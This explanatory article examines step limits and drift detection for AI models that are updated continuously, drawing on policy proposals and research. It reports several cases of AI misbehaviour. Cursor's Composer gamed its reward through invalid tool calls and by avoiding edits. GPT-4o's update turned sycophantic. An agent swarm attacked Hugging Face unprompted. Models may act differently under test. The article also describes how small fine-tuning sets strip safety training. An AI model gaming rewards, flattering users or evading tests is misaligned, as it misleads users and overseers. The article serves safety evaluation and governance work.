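# Step limits for AI models that are updated continuously or keep learning

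## Step limits, and models without generations

A step limit caps how much more capable an AI model may be than the last model its developer tested thoroughly. It is one of several proposals for slowing or staging the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Companies have mostly released these systems in generations, training and testing each model separately and selling it under a new name or number, so each model has a recognisable predecessor. Under a step limit, a company could make each generation somewhat more capable than the last, but not much more capable.

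The reason for limiting steps is that safety methods developed on one model may not work on a much more capable one. Suppose a developer has learned how to train a model to refuse help with cyberattacks, and how to spot the cases where that training failed. These methods are more likely to work on the next model if it is only a little more capable, because the two models will probably fail in similar ways. If the next model is far more capable, the methods may fail for reasons that nobody could have observed on the weaker one. For instance, the stronger model might recognize the signs of a test and behave differently during it.

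*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a research plan that rests on this reasoning. The plan treats AI development as a sequence of agents, numbered from 0, each with a fixed set of capabilities. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1 (making it pursue the aims its developers intend) and on evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, that is, hiding other aims behind good behaviour. The hope is that each agent can do the research the next one requires, as long as the gap between them stays small. The paper credits similar plans to Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, in 2022 and to Carlsmith and Clymer in 2025.

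Shorter steps mean more steps, and safety methods could fail to carry over at any of them. If they fail with probability p at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2% and 20 steps, that is about 67%. Halving the step size doubles n, so it lowers the total risk only if it also cuts p by more than about half. The case for a step limit therefore depends on large jumps being disproportionately dangerous, which is plausible but nobody has measured it.

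A cap on step size also differs from a fixed testing schedule. In *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, the speaker guesses that better software, as opposed to more computing power, drove about half of AI progress over the preceding five years, and argues that software progress might become ten times faster once AI can fully automate AI research. With one full test a year, a tenfold speed-up would mean far larger steps between tests, whereas a step limit would require more frequent tests.

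### Who asks for a slower pace

The most prominent recent call for a slowdown came from the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that companies slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His main reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, and he compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Step limits rest on the same reasoning, that findings from one model do not carry over to a dangerous one if the gap in capability is too large.

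In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on a trial basis, which starts when it finishes training a new model, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often a few months apart.

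OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a different proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on common limits that none will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, and that Pachocki did not specify the milestone or who would verify it. His main yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

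Others object to companies setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, pointing out that Amodei's company is winning that race. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill for one.

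A step limit restricts the difference between two models. Amodei's waiting period restricts time and Pachocki's limit is a ceiling, so neither company's proposal is strictly a step limit. But both assume, as a step limit does, that models come in distinct generations. A waiting period that starts when training ends requires training to have an end date. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Pachocki's measure as essentially the prediction error of the base model, which is the product of the first and largest stage of training. A company could keep changing the finished product for months without changing that number.

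### Train, freeze, evaluate, release

The assumption comes from the way developers have built language models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a cycle in which a company trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and then deploys it. Freezing matters because a government institute that tests a model and reports on it learns about the product only if the public then gets that same model. Companies in this cycle update their models in separate phases, in which they gather feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and release it. The institute's report stays valid until the next release.

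Much of AI governance depends on that validity. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "model-level governance" for measures based on a model's capability profile, such as tests for dangerous capabilities before release. These measures assume that the computing power and data used in training mostly fix what a model can do. According to the abstract of the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, many existing evaluation and alignment techniques also assume a single static base model.

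A full evaluation covers both what a model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). A step limit caps capabilities because capabilities determine how much damage a failure could cause. In Amodei's account of a July 2026 incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that a swarm with greater capabilities and the same propensities could have caused a catastrophe.

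Danger can also grow when a model's capabilities stay constant but its propensities worsen, and a cap on capability does not prevent this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights update according to what satisfies its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have honest reasons, such as authorised security testing. Over thousands of conversations, the updates make the assistant less likely to refuse. Its safety report could then be wrong even if it had gained no ability to write malware.

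### How a released model changes

The simplest break in the cycle is a silent update, in which a company changes a model's weights or settings and keeps selling it under the same name without an announcement. The company may well have tested the new version, but customers and outside evaluators cannot identify a new generation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that companies disclose little about how often they update their models, so a user cannot be sure that today's model is the same as yesterday's.

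After a model is released, customers can change it themselves by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, explains low-rank adaptation, a popular method that adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen base model. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt its Gemini models in this way. The base model stays as its developer tested it, but the developer may never have seen it combined with the added weights. Goemans and colleagues count narrow fine-tuning among the enhancements that cost little compared with the original training, and they doubt that developers can anticipate every modification.

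Continual learning is lasting change in a system's behaviour from what it meets after release, through stored memory or changed weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels according to where the change takes place:

- In-context learning happens within a single session. The system accumulates information over the turns of a conversation or a task, and loses it when the session ends.
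- Storage-based learning uses an external store, such as a memory file, a library of skills or a searchable set of documents. The system writes to the store and reads from it in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed.
- Parameter-based learning changes the weights themselves in response to experience, and the change persists across sessions.

A single system can combine all of these. In-context learning is the borderline case because its effects end with the session, though behaviour can change a lot during a long session.

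Researchers disagree about whether changes to a system's memory count as "continual learning". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to weights, and Goemans and colleagues say that it typically requires them. This narrower usage reflects a difference in how easily an operator can undo damage. Anyone can delete a harmful document from a store, but no reliable method exists for removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The wider usage of Pacchiardi and colleagues is more useful for a step limit. They describe a system by its behavioural profile, a list of its capabilities and propensities, and stored notes can alter that profile without any change to the weights.

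Even a system that learns all day changes in discrete steps, each time a program writes a new entry into a store or adds a small correction to the weights. After each update, the operator could save a copy, freeze it and fully evaluate it, and in principle a regulator could apply a step limit to every update. But updates can come faster than anyone can run full evaluations.

Suppose a full evaluation takes two weeks and the provider updates the system every day. When the report on one version appears, users already have a version fourteen updates newer. The provider can hold back all updates until the tests finish, which restores the old cycle and loses the benefit of frequent updates, or it can keep updating, so that every report describes a past version. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would have the same problem if each update counted as a new model, because the wait would restart every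 day.

Testing takes more work when a system learns separately from each user. Developers of older online-learning systems, which learned a series of well-defined tasks, could run comprehensive tests after every learning step. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this impossible for a general-purpose system that learns individually from each user, and they propose evaluating how its behaviour changes as it gains experience.

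### Continual learning in late 2026

The leading general-purpose assistants keep memories but, as far as published accounts show, do not change their weights during conversations. Transformer's article, from around the start of 2026, explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is using chat information stored in a separate database. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues still described the current generation of language models as largely static. The main obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new overwrites what it learned before. Safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model that can forget old skills could also forget to refuse harmful requests.

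Some narrower products do learn in use. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature in MVTec's industrial vision software that lets the software adapt to changing production environments. The maker of the programming tool Cursor retrains a model on its users' behaviour and releases new checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, at short intervals. In research, Google's Titans design pairs a frozen core model with a small memory module that updates its own weights whenever it receives surprising input, which puts the design between storage-based and parameter-based learning.

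A preprint from November 2026 went further, though on a small scale. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of graded maths answers and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. In eight sessions under one protocol, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The Rio Times found no independent replication. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

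Forecasts for continual learning differ widely. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a major bottleneck that the field would not overcome within the next few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. With a month of 2026 left, published work on frontier models falls well short of that forecast. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 article described continual learning at frontier scale as fairly distant.

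Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that the field needs a breakthrough. He expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz thinks language models could transform the world without continual learning. If they are right, the most consequential systems may keep their weights frozen between releases, and much of the change after testing will come through memory, fine-tuning and the provider's updates, all of which are already in use.

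## How small updates add up

Suppose a regulator limits how far each update may change a model's score on some test to s points. After n updates, the score may have moved by as much as n × s points. Over a year, that is at most two or three times s for a model updated two or three times, but it can be more than a thousand times s for a model updated several times a day.

The score comes close to that maximum only if most updates push it in the same direction. Random effects would largely cancel out. But companies often train repeatedly on the same signal, usually some measure of what users like, and a flaw in that signal affects every update in the same way.

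### Cursor's five-hour updates

Composer, one of the models that Cursor retrains on its users' behaviour, edits code and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026. RL is reinforcement learning, in which trainers give a model's outputs numerical rewards and adjust the weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Each cycle has five stages:

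1. Customers work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor's software records how they respond. One cycle collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
2. Cursor converts these responses into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The team runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions, meaning tasks on which it does clearly worse than before.
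5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

An earlier Cursor model, Tab, shows how the second stage can work. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab suggests nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which equals p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes Tab to make suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

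The method depends on frequent releases because its mathematics assumes that the training data come from the same version of the model that the company is training. Once the weights change, the old data no longer meet this assumption, and the company has to release the new version to users to collect more. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint of Tab and collecting the new data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

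Cursor ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different groups of users. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These figures measure how useful and fast the model is, but not other changes, such as whether it had become more willing to help write malware.

Cursor also found two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer received no penalty for a failed attempt that included one. Composer started making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do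 not explain how they noticed the problem.

The second case developed more gradually. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Programmers often want such questions, so any one update may have looked harmless or even good. But the reward never started to favour editing again, even when Composer rarely edited, and its rate of editing fell steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

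Limiting the size of each update would not have prevented such a slide. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the team behind the open-source training framework RLinf, reproduced the Tab method on a coding model with 1.5 billion weights. The team's training algorithm clips each update, which restricts how far the model can move in one step. They left out a second common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model. The model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 scored by a 32-billion-weight model from the same series. Another language model stood in for the users and graded the results, so programmers might have seen a smaller gain. The team wanted this change, but a series of clipped updates could also produce a large change that nobody wanted.

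Cursor also still sells named versions of its model. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), the company released Composer 2.5 in May and warned that training on artificial tasks had made it more prone to reward hacking. A step limit that compared only the named versions would leave out every checkpoint in between.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users provide some protection because people trying to finish their work notice bad code, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. This protection works only if users dislike the change. A year earlier, OpenAI had to withdraw an update within days of releasing it, even though users had preferred it in tests.

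### OpenAI's sycophantic update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness after its launch in May 2024. For each update, staff typically tested many minor changes to the training process separately, then combined them into a single model and evaluated it.

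OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

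The evidence that the combination caused the problem is limited. OpenAI wrote a week after the release that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a simpler cause in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They write that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. One change may therefore have caused most of the problem. Either way, testing the changes one by one had not revealed the problem.

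Tests of the combined model did not reveal the sycophancy either. OpenAI's engineers had produced many candidate versions and A/B tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

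A member of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had talked to HH and warned that it felt off. OpenAI maintains that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH because the users in the test had liked it, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

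The release reached all users on Friday, 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Even with a good test for sycophancy, comparing HH with GG would have measured only the latest increase, because GG's own sycophancy would have been the baseline.

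OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to publish more informative release notes.

### A year of tiny losses

Users noticed HH's flattery within a weekend, but a change spread over many small updates is much harder to notice. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and is updated every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year. If each update lowers the refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points, the model will refuse only about 77.5% of harmful requests after a year. The five-hour interval is Cursor's fastest pace, but the refusal figures are invented.

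How many test prompts would the provider need to notice? *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to do this kind of calculation for language models, and the standard formula for comparing two percentages is enough here. Let p₁ be the old refusal rate and p₂ the new one, and give each version its own random set of n prompts. Then

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power). The required number of prompts is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many prompts.

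| Updates since the comparison model | Time elapsed | Total loss | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 0.01 points | about 75 million |
| 10 | 2 days | 0.1 points | about 750,000 |
| 100 | 3 weeks | 1 point | about 8,200 |
| 500 | 15 weeks | 5 points | about 430 |
| 1,750 | 1 year | 17.5 points | about 60 |

The first row always applies to a provider that compares each version only with the one before it. To detect a loss, it would need about 75 million prompts per model every five hours, and with any realistic number it would find no significant loss all year. A provider that kept a copy of the original model could detect the yearly loss with about 60 prompts.

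Better statistics would help, but not nearly enough. The provider can ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers one by one, which removes the noise caused by some questions being harder than others. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites work showing that such pairing can make a test several times more powerful. Even if pairing cut the number of prompts needed to a tenth, each comparison would still take 7.5 million. Kaplan's own method uses pairing and reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points, which are hundreds of times larger than the steps in this example.

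Companies have samples this large for some purposes. Jain puts Tab's traffic at over 400 million requests a day, or about 83 million every five hours, and Cursor can see which suggestions users accept. But ordinary users rarely ask for help with a cyberattack, and when they do, someone has to judge whether the model refused. A provider can therefore detect much smaller changes in what users like than in what the model refuses to do.

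Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At a 5% significance level, 1,750 comparisons a year would produce about 88 false alarms even if the model never changed. A stricter level would reduce the number, but each test would then need still more prompts.

The provider could instead set a much smaller limit for each update, but the limit would have to be below 0.003 points to keep the yearly loss within 5 points. Checking one update against that limit would take about 900 million prompts per model.

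The example assumes that every update does a little harm. If each one were equally likely to raise or lower the refusal rate by 0.01 points, the typical change after a year would be only about 0.4 points, because the total of random steps typically grows with the square root of their number. Composer's falling editing rate is one documented case where the steps did not cancel out. No one knows how often refusal rates in commercial products drift in one direction like this, and comparing each version only with the previous one would not show it.

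### Comparing with a fixed reference

It is better to compare each new checkpoint with a reference model, the frozen checkpoint that last passed a full evaluation, than with the checkpoint just before it. The total change in capabilities or propensities since the reference model is called drift. If the changes from each update accumulate, drift eventually becomes large enough to measure.

Drug trials often require only that a new drug be not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, quality can decline through a series of successful trials, which medical statisticians call bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether the same could happen to diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. They simulated several approval rules, each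 of which required an update to be better on one of two accuracy measures and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

One simulation tracked software's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). The maker proposed updates that each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure lost. When the approval rule compared each proposal only with the last approved version, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715, and specificity fell by a similar amount. When the rule compared proposals with the initial version, sensitivity ended at 0.779.

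However, the initial version was a poor standard once the software had improved. In a second simulation, the proposals got better for fifteen rounds and then alternately worse and better. The rule that compared updates only with the initial version, whose sensitivity was 0.697, kept allowing updates that lost earlier gains, and the software finished at 0.749. When updates were compared with the last approved version instead, it finished at 0.801. A rule that required each update to hold up against all previously approved versions did well in both simulations, with final sensitivities of 0.778 and 0.799.

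A provider should therefore compare each update with the reference model to detect slow losses. It should also compare the update with the previous version to detect sudden losses, including the loss of recent improvements, and to identify which update caused them. Comparing with every earlier version, as in the rule that did best, would require a great deal of testing at 1,750 versions a year. Feng and colleagues simulated simple classifiers with two known measures of quality. A language model has far more properties that could change, but losses add up in the same way.

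Experiments on language models also support comparing an updated model with the original. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, on medical, legal and programming data in turn. Its safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Meanwhile, its score on the new subjects rose from 38.2 to 62.7 and its general knowledge hardly changed, so testing only those skills would have missed the loss of safety. The experiment shows that ordinary training on unrelated subjects can erode safety, but it used three large steps and does not show that 1,750 tiny ones would do the same.

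To guard against such losses, Guo and colleagues test the model on 200 harmful prompts after each round and compare its refusal rate with the original model's. If the rate falls below 95% of the original, they retrain the model on safety data. Comparing with the original matters because, if each version had to keep only 95% of its predecessor's refusal rate, twenty updates could each pass and leave the model with 36% of the original rate. In the example of tiny losses, a 200-prompt comparison with the previous version would detect a loss only by chance. A comparison with the original would reliably detect the loss once it reached about 8 points, after some 800 updates, or five and a half months.

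A drawback of a fixed reference is that it also flags intended improvements. Cursor retrains Composer to improve it, and a model that improves every day will soon differ from any fixed reference. If every difference led to an investigation, staff might learn to ignore the warnings, or the provider might stop improving the model to avoid them.

This objection is much weaker if the provider measures capabilities and propensities separately. A fall in refusals of harmful requests needs a warning, even if coding improves, but a rise does not. Feng and colleagues' approval rules similarly let an update improve on any measure but not fall too far on another.

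Gains in capability are different, because a step limit is supposed to count them even when everyone wants them. A warning can mean that a new full evaluation is due, rather than that the provider must undo the improvement. If the current checkpoint passes, it becomes the new reference, and the count restarts from there. Feng and colleagues suggest something similar for medical software, with automatic approval of updates and a comprehensive expert review every couple of years.

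The reference should move only after a full evaluation. If it moved automatically with each release, it would always be the previous version, and HH would have been judged against GG. A fixed reference doesn't help with a property that nobody tests. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had no sycophancy test to run on either version. But a provider that keeps its old checkpoints can run a new test on all of them and find out when the change began.

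## Measuring how far a model has moved

A provider that compares each checkpoint with a reference model needs a way to measure the difference, and researchers have not agreed on one. It could measure how much training went into an update, or how much the update changed the network's internals, the text it produces, or its test scores. These measures can give very different results for the same update.

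### Compute, time and data

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective May 2025) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the developer would get by training a baseline model with K times the compute.

To measure effective compute, a developer can train several models with the old method and plot their scores against compute. Suppose the old method scores 40% on a set of coding tasks with compute C, 46% with 2C and 52% with 4C. If a better method scores 52% with compute C, the new model has four times the effective compute of the old model that scored 40%, although both used the same amount of computing power.

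This makes different training methods comparable. Anthropic used a fourfold increase as one trigger for comprehensive testing, but outsiders can't easily calculate the increase because they lack the developer's curve. The result also depends on the choice of tasks, so a model that has improved at coding but not at biology has a different K for each subject. Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of several datasets and called the method an open research question.

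The definition also covers only pretrained models (base models). A model that changes every five hours through reinforcement learning gets no new pretraining. In principle, a developer could express gains made after pretraining in the same unit. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. However, Anthropic had no metric for the combined effect of fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). It counted calendar time instead and required new tests after six months of such improvements.

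Anyone can verify how much time has passed, but in six months a model might be updated once or, at Cursor's pace, nearly 900 times. A regulator could instead use the provider's training records to count the examples or words a model has learned from. This would account for the pace of updates, but equal amounts of data can have very different effects on a model.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) fine-tuned small open models on 5,000 synthetic news passages. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on questions about the new facts from 15.5% to 40.9%, but lowered its mathematics score from 49.9% to 24.5%. Fine-tuning on the same passages with low-rank adaptation lowered its mathematics score by only 6 points, and did not lower that of Qwen3-8B, a newer model.

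The models mostly lost skills they had gained in post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. For three of the four models, the correlation between a skill's gain in post-training and its later loss was 0.83 or higher; for the fourth it was 0.56. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pretrained state. They did not test refusals, but developers teach those in post-training too, so they may be just as easily lost.

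### Small inputs, large changes

Any cap on inputs is based on the assumption that a little training changes a model only a little. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that this was false for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

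The researchers first trained the models on small sets of harmful requests with compliant answers. Ten such examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo respond to nearly any harmful instruction, and the training cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make these models safe. In a second experiment, ten examples with no explicitly harmful content taught the models to put obedience first, and they then fulfilled almost any harmful request.

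In the third experiment, which is the most relevant to routine updates, Qi and colleagues used popular datasets of harmless instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. The models again became less safe, though less so than after the deliberate attacks. Guo and colleagues later found the same kind of safety loss in the same Llama model when they used medical, legal and programming data.

More recent work also needed very little data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models with 7 to 20 billion weights to be sycophantic, using ten passes over about 20 examples. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* mentions an experiment in which Jack Morris trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on a small collection of web text and turned it back into something like a base model.

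Training on a narrow subject can also change behaviour far outside it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The examples didn't mention the flaws or express any harmful intent. When the researchers asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, some answers were misogynistic and others expressed a wish to destroy humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

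*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Drake and Eberstadt used a general-purpose model of the same size. Fine-tuning all of its weights on the insecure code made only 0.3% of its answers misaligned, while low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer weights, made 3.4% misaligned on the same data. Which method does more damage depends on the data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. The results come from one family of models, and the researchers ran some of the experiments only once.

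Other follow-ups disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce it in 12 open models, of which only two became consistently misaligned. The effect appeared mostly in the largest models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) did produce the effect but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, but a difference in answer length largely explained the apparent cure.

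Researchers also disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that GPT-4o already had a "misaligned persona" from its earlier training and that the new data activated it. They also trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect data, and found that broad misalignment required about 75% of the data to be incorrect for code but only about 25% for health advice. A few flawed programs in a coding assistant's daily training data are therefore unlikely to cause broad misalignment by themselves.

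Neither the number of examples nor the number of trained weights limits how much behaviour can change, so a cap on either can't replace measuring the updated model. This evidence doesn't show that small updates usually cause large changes. In the most dramatic cases, the researchers chose the data to do harm, and a provider can screen for such data.

### Inside the network

The simplest measurement of the model itself is the distance between its old and new weights. If θ₀ is the list of the reference model's weights and θ the list after the update, the relative distance is

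‖θ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of squares. Anyone who has both sets of weights can calculate this in minutes, without writing a single test question. For closed models, that means the developer or an auditor with access.

*RAFT* (2026) uses this measure to compare two ways of fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by an average of 0.0524, or about 5% of their original size. The paper's method moved them by 0.0458 and preserved more of the model's general abilities. According to the paper, weight distance is not the only factor in forgetting.

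Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran a harder test in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then fine-tuned it only on the digits, using several methods, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The change in weights explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the formula used to measure the change. Some networks changed a great deal without forgetting, while others forgot after a small change.

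Counting how many weights have changed is no better. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network. In their own experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues found that this happened because the number format rounded small changes away. When they used a more precise format, the models performed just as well, but the changes were no longer confined to a small part of the weights.

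A developer can also compare activations, the values a network computes while it processes text. The developer runs both models on the same prompts and measures the average difference between their activations. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, this difference explained 52% to 55% of the forgetting, no better than the best measures of weight change.

The direction of the change can be more informative than its size. Drake and Eberstadt averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and called the difference between the two averages a "persona" direction. They measured how closely an update's effect on the activations followed that direction, on a scale from −1 (opposite direction) to +1 (same direction). The smallest low-rank update scored +0.17 and full fine-tuning scored −0.10, which is consistent with the higher rate of misaligned answers after low-rank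 training.

This direction also affects behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt added it to the activations of a related model, 2.8% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing it from a model that had learned bad medical advice cut the rate from 21% to 10%. The remaining misaligned answers must have other causes, so an alarm based only on this direction would miss them.

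Different misaligned models may share internal mechanisms, which would make such an alarm more widely useful. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their role in misalignment. Three of the top five heads were in the same place in every fine-tuned model studied. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from activations recorded beforehand. A provider might use such predictions to decide which updates need closer tests.

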